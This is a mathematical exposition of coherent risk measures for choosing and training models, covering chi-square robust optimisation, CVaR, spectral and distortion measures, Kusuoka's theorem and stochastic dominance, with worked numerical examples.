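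Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, studied $\varphi(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$, which gives the chi-square divergence, with radius $\rho/n$. They started from a statistical guarantee that, with high probability, a model's true expected loss is at most its training average plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\text{variance}/n}$ and a smaller term. This suggests minimising the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation, but that sum is usually not convex in the model's parameters, even for a convex loss. The worst case over the ball nearly equals the sum, and it is convex whenever the loss is.

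To see why, write $q_i = 1/n + u_i$, where the changes $u_i$ sum to zero. If $\mu$ is the average loss and $s$ its standard deviation, then

$$\sum_i q_i x_i = \mu + \sum_i u_i (x_i - \mu).$$

The radius limits the sum of the squared changes to $2\rho/n^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is therefore at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\rho}}{n} \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\; s.$$

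Equality holds when each change is proportional to $x_i - \mu$, so cases gain weight in proportion to how far they exceed the average. This is possible as long as no weight falls below zero.

In the running example, let $\rho = 5$. Then $\sqrt{2\rho/n} = 1$, and the penalty is one standard deviation. The worst expected loss is $2.0 + 2.76 = 4.76$ for A and $2.3 + 0.46 = 2.76$ for B. The total weight on each of A's loss values shows how the two kinds of limit differ.

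| A's loss | Number of cases | Original weight | Worst case, CVaR at 0.8 | Worst case, chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Expected loss | | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.76 |

When the formula would require negative weights, the ball gives a lower and better result than the penalty. For the model that loses 10 on nine cases and nothing on the tenth, the worst permitted reweighting gives the tenth case no weight. The result falls from 12 to 10, the same score as the model that always loses 10. Duchi and Namkoong show that if all losses lie within a range of width $M$, the gap between penalty and ball is at most $2M\rho/n$. The penalty shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap soon becomes negligible compared with the penalty.

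Kuhn and colleagues prove that other smooth divergences lead to the same penalty, apart from a rescaling of the radius, when the radius is small and the loss is bounded. For larger balls the choice of divergence matters, especially when the ball is centred on a fitted model instead of a finite sample. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse (2015) compared how much heavier different balls allow a model's tails to become. Around a light-tailed model such as the normal distribution, a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $\varphi(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, contains a broad range of tail behaviour, while balls based on polynomial divergences contain nothing with qualitatively heavier tails. An engineer who fears rare disasters can therefore exclude them through the choice of $\varphi$ without noticing.

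### Upper previsions and sure loss

In Walley's theory of imprecise probability, the same sets come from the prices people will accept. *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2001) interprets $R(X)$ as the lowest fee for which a person would take on the loss $X$, and applies two consistency tests to such fees.

The weaker test is avoiding sure loss. A person passes it if no combination of losses, each taken on at the stated fee, is certain to cost more than the fees bring in. Formally, for all losses $X_1, \dots, X_m$ and all amounts $s_1, \dots, s_m \ge 0$,

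$$\sup_\omega \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j\big(R(X_j) - X_j(\omega)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\omega$ ranges over the possible cases.

VaR can fail this test. In an example adapted from Pelessoni and Vicig, an organisation runs ten models side by side, and each loses 1 in a different one of ten equally likely cases and nothing otherwise. Each model has a positive loss with probability 0.1, so its VaR at level 0.9 is 0. But exactly one model fails in each case, so the organisation is certain to lose 1. At any level above 0.9, each model's VaR is 1 and the problem disappears. More generally, if there are $m$ possible cases, VaR avoids sure loss at every level above $1 - 1/m$.

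$R$ avoids sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution $q$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}_q[X] \le R(X)$ for every loss $X$. In the example, $q$ would have to give each of the ten cases probability 0, which is impossible. Coherence, the stronger test, holds when $R(X)$ is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_q[X]$ over all such $q$, which is why Walley's upper previsions coincide with coherent risk measures. In terms of fees, coherence also requires that no fee be higher than the person's other fees imply. If the person would take on some other losses at their stated fees, and taking on $X$ at its stated fee would always leave them better off than that, they should accept $X$ for less.

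The mean plus one standard deviation passes only one of the two tests. It avoids sure loss because it is never below the expected loss, but it sets a fee of 12 for a loss that never exceeds 10. Walley's "natural extension" corrects such a measure by taking the largest expected loss over all probability distributions whose expectations never exceed the measure. Here, that means discarding the reweightings with negative weights, which leaves exactly the chi-square ball. Duchi and Namkoong's worst case is therefore the natural extension of the variance penalty. A measure that fails to avoid sure loss cannot be corrected this way, because no probability distribution meets that condition.

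Avoiding sure loss is a weak test. Expected loss, the largest possible loss and every coherent measure between them pass it, so it cannot help anyone choose among them. It also does not support all four axioms, since Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions for Risk Measurement*, describe a wider class of measures that always avoid sure loss but need not be positively homogeneous. The test applies to fees stated at a single time, so consistency over a sequence of decisions requires separate arguments.

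### Hallucinated ambiguity

An engineer with a training set has only the empirical distribution, and she has good reason to believe it is not quite the true one. If she also guards against nearby distributions, she treats a problem with given probabilities as one with unknown probabilities. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated ambiguity", to distinguish it from Ellsberg's second urn, where the ambiguity is part of the problem. They extend the idea to everyone who uses a coherent risk measure other than expected loss. Such a person may have a definite distribution in mind but discounts their own belief in it.

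This is mathematically correct, but it does not by itself justify the measure. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), which concerns a planner who allocates treatments, states that the planner's choice of risk measure determines the ambiguity set. A set derived from the measure cannot be evidence for it. Suppose a thoroughly tested ten-sided die decides which of A's losses occurs. CVaR at level 0.8 is still 6, the expected loss if the worst face came up half the time, though nobody believes that it will. Someone who prefers B here does so because of how bad a loss of 10 is, and the imagined distributions only restate that preference.

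The justification can run the other way when there is independent evidence about which distributions are possible. Föllmer and Weber mention the Turner Review, a British regulator's report on the 2008 financial crisis, which criticised excessive reliance on a single model built from past observations. Sampling error is another source of doubt. If it is the reason for using a set of distributions, the set should shrink as data accumulate, as it does with Duchi and Namkoong's radius. With $\rho = 5$, their penalty is one standard deviation for ten cases and a tenth of one for a thousand, so their method approaches expected loss as the number of cases grows. CVaR at a fixed level stays at 6 for A however many observations confirm A's loss distribution, so sampling error cannot be the reason for using it.

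Evidence about change also tends to indicate which cases will become more common, but law-invariant measures cannot use this information. If the set behind such a measure contains one reweighting, it contains every rearrangement of those weights among equally likely cases. Suppose that two of the ten cases are elderly patients, and a hospital expects their share to lie between 20 and 40 percent in future, with nothing else changing. If A's losses on the elderly patients are 2 and 10, its worst expected loss is 3.0, while B's is at most 2.48 whichever of its losses fall on them, so the hospital should choose B. If A's losses on them are 1 and 2, its worst expected loss is only 2.0, while B's is at least 2.3, so the hospital should choose A. CVaR at level 0.8 is 6 for A and 3 for B in both situations, so it favours B in both.

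Even with a well-founded set, the rule of deciding by its worst distribution needs a justification. Kuhn and colleagues cite psychological and neuroscientific findings that many people have a low tolerance for ambiguity. These findings explain why the rule appeals to people, but they do not show that it is a good rule. In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it in 1989 from axioms about preference, under the name maxmin expected utility. *Robust risk measures* (2026) objects that worst cases are often too conservative and depend too heavily on the chosen radius, and proposes averaging over a ball around the loss instead. If the engineer assigns a probability to each distribution in the set and averages the expected losses, the result is the expected loss under a single mixed distribution, and the ambiguity is gone. To prefer the worst case, she needs a reason not to assign those probabilities,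 just as people who prefer Ellsberg's first urn decline to assign probabilities to the possible contents of the second.

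## Weighting losses by rank: CVaR and spectral risk measures

A person who trusts the given probabilities may still want large losses to count for more than small ones. One way to do this is to sort the possible losses by size and give each a weight that depends on its rank. CVaR gives the largest losses equal weight and the others none. Spectral risk measures allow any weights that never fall as the losses grow.

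### CVaR as an average of quantiles

For a level $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1, CVaR is the average of the quantiles above that level:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 F_X^{-1}(q)\,dq.$$

For ten equally likely cases, the quantile function is a staircase with steps of width 0.1, and the integral adds up the areas of the steps to the right of $\alpha$. At level 0.5, the heights of these steps are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 10 for A, which average 3.4, and 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 for B, which average 2.6. At level 0.8, the averages are 6 and 3, matching the reweighting calculation.

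If $\alpha$ falls inside a step, only part of a case counts. The worst 15 percent of A's losses consist of the 10 and half of a case with a loss of 2, so at level 0.85

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.85}(A) = \frac{0.1 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 2}{0.15} \approx 7.33.$$

CVaR is the mean of the losses beyond VaR for continuous distributions, but not when several cases share the same loss. At level 0.8, A has a VaR of 2 and a CVaR of 6, but its losses of at least 2 average 4, and its losses above 2 average 10. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) work through similar examples in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* to correct the common belief that CVaR is always the mean of the losses beyond VaR.

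The difference matters because the simpler measure, the mean of the losses at or above VaR, is not coherent. In an example adapted from *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002), two models each lose 100 with probability 4 percent and nothing otherwise, and they never fail together. At level 0.95 each has a VaR of 0. Every loss is at least 0, so the simpler mean is the expected loss, 4. Together the models lose 100 with probability 8 percent, so their combined VaR is 100. The simpler mean for the pair is also 100, which violates subadditivity because it is more than $4 + 4$. CVaR is 80 for each model and 100 for the pair, which satisfies subadditivity. CVaR also changes gradually with the level. For A, it rises to 10 without a jump, whereas the simpler mean jumps from 4 to 10 as the level passes 0.9.

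### The minimisation formula

The integral is awkward to use in training, because the quantiles move whenever the model changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that does not mention them:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(X-c,\,0)]}{1-\alpha} \right\}.$$

Suppose a firm must set aside a reserve $c$ before it knows its loss, and each unit of loss beyond the reserve costs it $1/(1-\alpha)$, perhaps because it has to borrow at short notice. The expression in braces is the firm's expected total cost, and CVaR is the lowest expected cost the firm can achieve by choosing $c$.

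The best reserve is a quantile. If the firm raises $c$ by a small amount $h$, it pays $h$ more for the reserve. It also saves $h/(1-\alpha)$ whenever the loss exceeds $c$. The cost therefore changes at the rate

$$1 - \frac{P(X > c)}{1-\alpha} = \frac{F_X(c) - \alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

This rate is negative while $F_X(c)$ is below $\alpha$ and positive above it, so the cost is lowest where $F_X(c)$ crosses $\alpha$. That value of $c$ is the quantile at level $\alpha$, or VaR. When $c$ equals VaR, the expected excess $\mathbb{E}[\max(X-c, 0)]$ is the integral of $F_X^{-1}(q) - c$ over $q$ from $\alpha$ to 1. Dividing it by $1-\alpha$ gives the average of the upper quantiles minus $c$, and adding $c$ gives CVaR.

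For A at level 0.8, where the excess costs 5 per unit, the total is 10 with no reserve, 7 with a reserve of 1 and 6 with a reserve of 2. It then rises to 10 at a reserve of 10. At level 0.9 the excess costs 10 per unit, and every reserve from 2 to 10 gives a total of 10. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved the formula for losses they assumed, for simplicity, to be continuous. Acerbi and Tasche show that it holds for any loss with a finite mean, and that the minimisers are exactly the quantiles at level $\alpha$.

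The formula is useful because a learner can minimise over $c$ and the model's parameters $\theta$ at the same time. With $n$ training cases, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,c} \; c + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(\ell(\theta, z_i) - c,\; 0\big).$$

If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the expression is jointly convex in $\theta$ and $c$. The learner never has to compute a quantile, and the final $c$ is a VaR of the chosen model's loss.

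Rockafellar and Uryasev tried the method on a portfolio of eleven Japanese shares and options, with 1,000 simulated outcomes for the next day and a level of 0.95. Adjusting the best single position reduced the portfolio's CVaR by 82 percent, and adjusting four positions together reduced it by 98 percent. One hedged portfolio had a negative VaR, meaning that with probability 0.95 it would gain at least a certain amount. Its average loss in the remaining 5 percent of outcomes was nearly six times that amount.

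### From CVaR to spectral measures

CVaR at level 0.8 depends only on the worst fifth of losses. If A lost 2 in each of its eight best cases, instead of 0, 1 or 2, its CVaR would still be 6. Acerbi observed that an investor who cares about such differences needs a measure with some weight at every level. He therefore considered weighted averages of all the quantiles,

$$R_w(X) = \int_0^1 w(q)\, F_X^{-1}(q)\,dq.$$

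The expected loss has $w(q) = 1$ throughout. CVaR has $w(q) = 0$ below $\alpha$ and $1/(1-\alpha)$ above it. For $n$ equally likely cases, the $i$-th smallest loss gets the weight $w_i$, the integral of $w$ from $(i-1)/n$ to $i/n$.

With $w(q) = 2q$, the weights of ten cases are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19 percent. They are also the probabilities that the first, second, third and later losses in the sorted list are the larger of two independent draws from the ten cases, with ties going to the higher rank. In general, the larger of two draws is at most $x$ with probability $F_X(x)^2$, and its mean is $\int_0^1 2q\,F_X^{-1}(q)\,dq$. The measure is therefore the expected worse of two independent draws. For A it is

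$$0.32 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 2 + 0.19 \times 10 = 3.12,$$

and for B it is $0.49 \times 2 + 0.51 \times 3 = 2.51$.

*Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* (2011) uses an exponential spectrum, $w(q) = k e^{-k(1-q)}/(1-e^{-k})$, where a larger $k$ means stronger risk aversion. With $k = 5$, the worst tenth of losses gets about 40 percent of the weight.

### Which weights are coherent

Acerbi proved that $R_w$ is coherent if and only if $w$ is nonnegative, non-decreasing and integrates to one. Positive homogeneity holds for any $w$, because doubling a loss doubles all its quantiles. The other axioms correspond to the conditions on $w$.

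Adding a constant $c$ to the loss adds $c$ to every quantile, so $R_w$ changes by $c$ times the integral of $w$. $R_w$ is therefore translation equivariant if and only if $w$ integrates to one.

If $X \le Y$ in every case, each quantile of $X$ is at most the same quantile of $Y$, so nonnegative weights make $R_w$ monotone. Conversely, if the total weight between two levels is negative, $R_w$ is not monotone. For a loss whose quantile is constant between those levels, raising the loss there by an amount too small to change the order of the losses lowers $R_w$.

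Subadditivity is the reason why $w$ must not decrease. Suppose there are two equally likely cases, and the smaller loss gets weight 0.6 and the larger one 0.4. Let $X$ be 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, and let $Y$ be 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Then $R_w(X) = 0.8$ and $R_w(Y) = 0.4$. The sum is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so

$$R_w(X+Y) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4 > 1.2.$$

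$Y$ partly offsets $X$, so their sum is more even, but these weights assign a higher risk to more even losses. Acerbi's proof applies the same swap to two neighbouring slices of an arbitrary $w$. VaR fails for this reason, because all its weight lies at the single level $\alpha$ and none on the larger losses above it.

It remains to show that non-decreasing weights are enough. VaR is not subadditive, so *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that one cannot prove the coherence of $R_w$ merely by calling it an average of quantiles. A short proof uses a fact about sorting. Take $n$ equally likely cases and the weights $w_1 \le \dots \le w_n$, and hand out the weights to the cases in any order. The weighted total is largest when larger losses have larger weights, because if they do not, swapping two weights raises the total or leaves it unchanged. $R_w(X)$ is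 therefore the largest total that any assignment of these weights can produce. The assignment that is worst for $X+Y$ is also one of the possible assignments for $X$ and for $Y$, so

$$R_w(X+Y) \le R_w(X) + R_w(Y).$$

*Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the continuous version of this argument and identifies the set of reweightings that defines a spectral measure. For equally likely cases, that set can consist of all rearrangements of one list of weights.

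### Distorted probabilities

An insurer can price a large claim by dividing it into layers, such as the first euro, the second euro and so on. The insurer pays for the layer at height $x$ only if the claim exceeds $x$. For a nonnegative loss, the expected loss is the sum of the expected payments on all the layers, $\int_0^\infty P(X > x)\,dx$. A distortion risk measure applies an increasing function $\varphi$, with $\varphi(0) = 0$ and $\varphi(1) = 1$, to each probability before adding them up:

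$$R_\varphi(X) = \int_0^\infty \varphi\big(P(X > x)\big)\,dx.$$

If the loss can be negative but has a lower bound, one can add a constant to make it nonnegative and subtract the constant from the result.

Every spectral measure has this form. The cases in which the loss exceeds $x$ are the worst $t = P(X > x)$ share, and their total weight under the spectrum is

$$\varphi(t) = \int_{1-t}^1 w(q)\,dq.$$

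Both formulas therefore add up the same layers with the same weights. Differentiating $\varphi$ gives $\varphi'(t) = w(1-t)$, which is non-increasing in $t$ exactly when $w$ is non-decreasing in $q$, so a non-decreasing spectrum corresponds to a concave distortion.

For $w(q) = 2q$ the distortion is $\varphi(t) = 1-(1-t)^2$. A exceeds every level from 0 up to 1 with probability 0.8, every level from 1 up to 2 with probability 0.4, and every level from 2 up to 10 with probability 0.1. The distorted probabilities are 0.96, 0.64 and 0.19, so the measure is

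$$1 \times 0.96 + 1 \times 0.64 + 8 \times 0.19 = 3.12,$$

as before. CVaR at level 0.8 has $\varphi(t) = \min(5t, 1)$, which raises the three probabilities to 1, 1 and 0.5 and gives $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$.

Authors differ in which probability they distort. In *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) distort the probability that the loss stays below a level, so their risk-averse distortions are convex.

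A loss that equals 1 if an event $E$ happens and 0 otherwise has the risk $\varphi(P(E))$. This number is an upper probability in Walley's sense, the largest probability that any distribution in the set $\mathcal{Q}$ gives to the event. Fröhlich and Williamson consider spectral measures special because these upper probabilities determine the whole measure. $R_\varphi(X)$ is the largest expected loss over all distributions that give no event $E$ a probability above $\varphi(P(E))$. Other coherent measures can agree on the upper probability of every event and still differ on losses with more than two values.

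### Mixtures of CVaR

A weighted average of coherent measures is coherent, so averaging CVaR at several levels gives new coherent measures. All spectral measures can be built this way, because the area under the graph of $w$ can be divided into horizontal strips. Where $w$ rises by a height $h$ at level $\alpha$, a strip of that height runs from $\alpha$ to 1. The strip is the spectrum of CVaR at level $\alpha$ multiplied by the strip's area, $h(1-\alpha)$. These areas are the weights in the average. They sum to one because the total area under $w$ is one, and none is negative because $w$ never falls. For example, the spectrum $2q$ rises at a constant rate, so it mixes CVaR over all levels with density $2(1-\alpha)$.

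The simplest mixture combines the mean with CVaR at a single level:

$$(1-m)\,\mathbb{E}[X] + m\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X).$$

Sarykalin and colleagues recommend mixing CVaR at different levels when the model of the extreme tail is poor, because CVaR alone may perform badly on new data. If the mix includes the mean, reducing the loss in any single case lowers the score, as long as $m$ is below 1.

At level 0.8 the mixture is $2.0 + 4.0m$ for A and $2.3 + 0.7m$ for B, so B is preferable when $m$ exceeds $1/11$. At $m = 1/11$, each case in the worst fifth has 1.5 times the weight of any other case. A decision maker may find this ratio easier to judge than the value of $m$.

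| Measure | Spectrum $w(q)$ | Distortion $\varphi(t)$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1$ | $t$ | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Mean and CVaR at 0.8, $m = 1/11$ | $10/11$ up to 0.8, then $15/11$ | $(10t + \min(5t,1))/11$ | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Worse of two draws | $2q$ | $1-(1-t)^2$ | 3.12 | 2.51 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | $0$ up to 0.5, then $2$ | $\min(2t,1)$ | 3.40 | 2.60 |
| Mean and CVaR at 0.8, $m = 1/2$ | $0.5$ up to 0.8, then $3$ | $(t + \min(5t,1))/2$ | 4.00 | 2.65 |
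| Exponential, $k = 5$ | $5e^{-5(1-q)}/(1-e^{-5})$ | $(1-e^{-5t})/(1-e^{-5})$ | 5.03 | 2.78 |
| CVaR at 0.8 | $0$ up to 0.8, then $5$ | $\min(5t,1)$ | 6.00 | 3.00 |

Only mild risk aversion is needed to prefer B, which has a lower CVaR than A at every level above 0.15. With each option's losses sorted from smallest to largest, A's loss exceeds B's only in the last position, by 7, and is lower by a total of 10 across the others. A therefore has the lower weighted loss under equal weights, but a moderate shift of weight towards the last position reverses the ranking.

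The minimisation formula also extends to mixtures. A mixture of finitely many CVaRs needs one threshold $c$ for each level. For a general bounded spectrum, Bäuerle and Glauner use a result that Pichler proved in 2015, in which an increasing convex function $g$ replaces the thresholds:

$$R_w(X) = \min_g \left\{ \mathbb{E}[g(X)] + \int_0^1 g^*(w(q))\,dq \right\}, \qquad g^*(y) = \sup_x \{xy - g(x)\}.$$

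The definition of $g^*$ implies that $xy$ is at most $g(x) + g^*(y)$. Setting $x = F_X^{-1}(q)$ and $y = w(q)$ and integrating over $q$ shows that $R_w(X)$ is at most the expression in braces for every $g$. The two are equal when the slope of $g$ at each loss $x$ is $w(F_X(x))$, the weight at that loss's rank.

For any single model, a spectral measure can be written as the mean of a transformed loss plus a constant, but the best transformation depends on the model's loss distribution. For CVaR at level 0.8, the function $g(x) = 2 + 5\max(x-2, 0)$ has a mean of 6 for A, which is A's CVaR. For B its mean is 3.5, but B's CVaR is 3, and getting that value requires a threshold of 3 instead of 2. Using $g$ as the loss function for every model would therefore not reproduce CVaR.

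### Comonotonic additivity

Two losses are comonotonic if, whenever one gets worse from one case to another, the other gets worse or stays the same. Neither loss can then hedge the other. Storm damage to two neighbouring houses is comonotonic if both losses rise with the wind speed and depend on nothing else.

For comonotonic losses, every spectral measure satisfies

$$R_w(X+Y) = R_w(X) + R_w(Y).$$

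If a single ordering of the cases sorts two losses, it also sorts their sum, so each quantile of the sum is the sum of the two losses' quantiles. A spectral risk measure applies the same weights to the quantiles of all three, so the risk of the sum equals the sum of the two risks. *Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* describes this as the limiting case of subadditivity, in which diversification has no effect.

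This property, together with law invariance, almost singles out the spectral measures among the coherent ones. Suppose that $R$ has both properties and that events of every probability exist. If we split a loss into layers, as the insurer did, the layers are comonotonic, so $R$ of the loss is the sum of its values on the layers. Each layer pays a fixed amount if some event happens, and by law invariance its risk depends only on that amount and the event's probability. If $\varphi(t)$ is the risk of a payment of 1 with probability $t$, then $R$ is the distortion risk measure with distortion function $\varphi$.

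Subadditivity then makes $\varphi$ concave. If two events each have probability $t$ and both happen with probability $t-h$, then at least one happens with probability $t+h$. Paying 1 for each event that happens is the same as paying 1 if at least one happens and another 1 if both do. The last two payments are comonotonic, so $\varphi(t+h) + \varphi(t-h) \le 2\varphi(t)$.

The word "almost" is necessary because $\varphi$ may jump at zero. According to Huang, Kusuoka showed in 2001 that the measures with these properties are exactly the mixtures of a spectral measure and the largest possible loss. No spectrum can produce the largest possible loss by itself, because that would need infinite weight at $q = 1$.

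The worst-case expected loss over Duchi and Namkoong's chi-square ball is coherent and law-invariant but not spectral. With the radius used earlier, it is 4.76 for A. A can be split into a loss of 1 with probability 0.8, a further 1 with probability 0.4 and a further 8 with probability 0.1. The worst-case expected losses for these layers are 1, 0.89 and 3.2, which add up to 5.09. This total exceeds the value for A, although no layer hedges another, because each layer has its own worst distribution within the ball. Under a spectral measure, a single assignment of weights is worst for all the layers.

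Whether this counts against the ball is debatable. *Extreme Spectral Risk Measures* reports an argument that spectral measures are the only really interesting coherent measures, and adds that law invariance amounts to being estimable from data. The second claim is too strong, because anyone with labelled data can estimate the largest of several groups' mean losses, which is coherent but not law-invariant. Comonotonic additivity is a natural requirement for a supervisor who wants to grant capital relief only for real diversification, but someone who uses the ball to allow for sampling error has no obvious reason to insist on it.

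Additivity can also hold for losses that are not comonotonic. Huang proves that a spectral measure is additive for two losses exactly when some assignment of its weights to the cases gives the largest weighted average for both. For CVaR it is enough that the two losses share the same worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases, in any order. Suppose a second model has the same losses as A, except that the 10 and one of the 2s are swapped. Each model has a CVaR of 6 at level 0.8, and together they have 12, even though their losses of 10 occur in different cases. With the spectrum $2q$, each scores 3.12, but together they score 6.08 instead of 6.24, because the worst case gets more weight than the second worst and the two models have different worst cases.

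## How the measures relate, and how one is chosen

The worst case over a chi-square ball is the largest of many spectral measures, one for each list of weights in the ball, but is not itself spectral. Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that every law-invariant coherent measure is the largest of a set of spectral measures. All these measures therefore rank some pairs of models the same way, and a choice between measures is needed only for the other pairs.

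### Kusuoka's theorem

Under two conditions explained below, a law-invariant risk measure $R$ is coherent if and only if there is a set $\mathcal{M}$ of probability distributions over the levels $\alpha$ such that

$$R(X) = \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \int_0^1 \text{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\,d\mu(\alpha).$$

Each $\mu$ describes a mixture of CVaRs, with the largest possible loss as CVaR at level 1. A spectral measure needs only one mixture.

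For equally likely cases, the theorem follows from results in the previous two sections. A coherent measure is the largest expected loss over a set of reweightings, each of which is a list of weights on the cases. If the measure is law-invariant, the set can include every rearrangement of each list. The worst rearrangement of a list gives the largest weights to the largest losses. The expected loss under that rearrangement is a spectral measure, and therefore a mixture of CVaRs. $R$ is the largest of these mixtures over all the lists.

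One condition is that either the cases are equally likely or events of every probability exist. Suppose instead that there are only two cases, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. No two different losses have the same distribution, so every risk measure is law-invariant, including the one that equals the loss in the first case. That measure is coherent, but it assigns 0 to a loss that is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, which has a mean of 0.6. It is therefore not a mixture of CVaRs, because such a mixture is never below the mean.

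The other condition is the Fatou property, a form of continuity. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) describes it as nonrestrictive, and Föllmer and Weber report that it follows from law invariance for bounded losses on a space with events of every probability.

Different sets $\mathcal{M}$ can give the same measure, because adding a mixture whose value is never the largest does not change the measure. Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, proved that among the closed sets that give the same measure, one is contained in all the others. For a spectral measure, this smallest set has a single member.

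The theorem also rules out some imprudent measures, because under the same conditions every law-invariant coherent measure other than expected loss exceeds the mean for any loss that varies. Judging a model by a single best-guess scenario is coherent but not law-invariant on such a space.

### When all the measures give the same ranking

If the CVaR of $X$ is no higher than that of $Y$ at every level, then every mixture of CVaRs is also no higher for $X$, and so is the largest value over any set of mixtures. $X$ therefore does at least as well as $Y$ under every law-invariant coherent measure. The converse also holds, because CVaR at each level is itself a law-invariant coherent measure.

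Economists call this relation second-order stochastic dominance and usually define it through expected utility. For losses, the definition is that $\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \le \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$ for every increasing convex function $u$, a penalty that grows ever faster with the loss. To see that the two definitions agree, consider the penalties $\max(x-c, 0)$. If $X$ has the smaller expected penalty for every $c$, Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula gives it the smaller CVaR at every level. The other direction follows from

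$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X-c,0)] = \max_{\alpha}\,(1-\alpha)\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) - c\big).$$

The expression on the right is the integral of $F_X^{-1}(q) - c$ from $\alpha$ to 1. This integral is largest when $\alpha$ is the level at which the quantile passes $c$. On a bounded range, every increasing convex function is a constant plus a mixture of these penalties, so the result extends to all such functions.

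Subtracting 0.3 from every loss in B gives it the same mean as A and a lower CVaR at every level above 0, so the adjusted B does at least as well as A under every law-invariant coherent measure. At level 0.9, however, VaR is 2 for A and 2.7 for the adjusted B, which reverses the ranking.

This failure of VaR suggests a better reason for subadditivity than the argument about mergers. Föllmer and Weber cite a 2009 theorem of Song and Yan on law-invariant measures that are monotone, translation equivariant and positively homogeneous. Such a measure is coherent exactly when it respects second-order dominance and is subadditive for comonotonic losses. VaR is additive for comonotonic losses, so the only condition it violates is second-order dominance. Someone who ranks models and never merges them may not care about subadditivity, but would hardly want a model to score worse because its losses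 are less spread out around the same mean.

Neither A nor the original B dominates the other. Fröhlich and Williamson propose reporting a model's performance as a curve of CVaR against $\alpha$, which makes such cases easy to see. A's curve starts below B's, crosses it at level 0.15, where both are about 2.35, and stays above it at higher levels. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models only if their curves cross, in which case each model ranks first under some coherent measure.

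They also consider the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show inequality. It plots the share of the total loss that falls on the fraction $q$ of cases with the lowest losses. At $q = 0.9$, this share is 50 percent for A and 87 percent for B. When models have the same mean loss, the Lorenz curve orders them exactly as the CVaR curve does. They prefer CVaR curves because the Lorenz curve does not depend on the level of losses, so doubling all of A's losses would leave its Lorenz curve unchanged.

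### The fundamental function

When the curves cross, someone has to choose a measure. A simple way to start is with losses that take only two values. Fröhlich and Williamson define a measure's fundamental function $\varphi(t)$ as the risk it assigns to losing 1 with probability $t$ and nothing otherwise. For a spectral measure, this is the distortion function.

Other measures can share the same function. The "Dutch" risk measure, which comes from actuarial science, adds to the mean the average amount by which losses exceed it:

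$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}[X] + \mathbb{E}[\max(X - \mathbb{E}[X],\,0)].$$

For a loss of 1 with probability $t$, the Dutch measure is $t + t(1-t) = 2t - t^2$. The spectral measure with $w(q) = 2q$, which is the expected worse of two draws, has the same fundamental function, $\varphi(t) = 2t - t^2$. The two measures still differ for A, where the Dutch measure is $2.0 + 0.1 \times 8 = 2.8$ and the spectral measure is 3.12. They agree for B because it has only two loss values and so amounts to a sure loss of 2 plus a loss of 1 with probability 0.3. Any coherent measure with this fundamental function therefore gives $2 + \varphi(0.3) = 2.51$ for B.

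Among the law-invariant coherent measures with a given concave $\varphi$, the spectral one is always the largest. By Kusuoka's theorem, such a measure is the largest of several distortion risk measures, with distortion functions $\varphi_j$, and at each $t$ the largest $\varphi_j(t)$ is $\varphi(t)$. Hence, for a nonnegative loss,

$$R(X) = \sup_j \int_0^\infty \varphi_j\big(P(X > x)\big)\,dx \;\le\; \int_0^\infty \varphi\big(P(X > x)\big)\,dx.$$

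The left side applies one distortion to every layer of the loss, while the right side takes the worst distortion for each layer separately.

There is also a smallest measure with the same function. A concave distortion that equals $\varphi(t)$ at $t$ lies on or above the line segments from $(0,0)$ to $(t, \varphi(t))$ and from $(t, \varphi(t))$ to $(1,1)$. Together these segments form the distortion function of a mixture of the mean and CVaR at level $1-t$. The largest such mixture over all $t$ is therefore a lower bound for $R$, and Fröhlich and Williamson show that this bound is coherent. For $\varphi(t) = 2t - t^2$ the bound is the Dutch measure, so every law-invariant coherent measure with this function gives A a value between 2.8 and 3.12. For CVaR, and for a mixture of the mean and one CVaR, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the function determines the measure.

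They regard the spectral measure as the natural choice for someone who has specified only $\varphi$. It is the cautious choice, but judgements about single events do not by themselves require it, because the Dutch measure fits them too.

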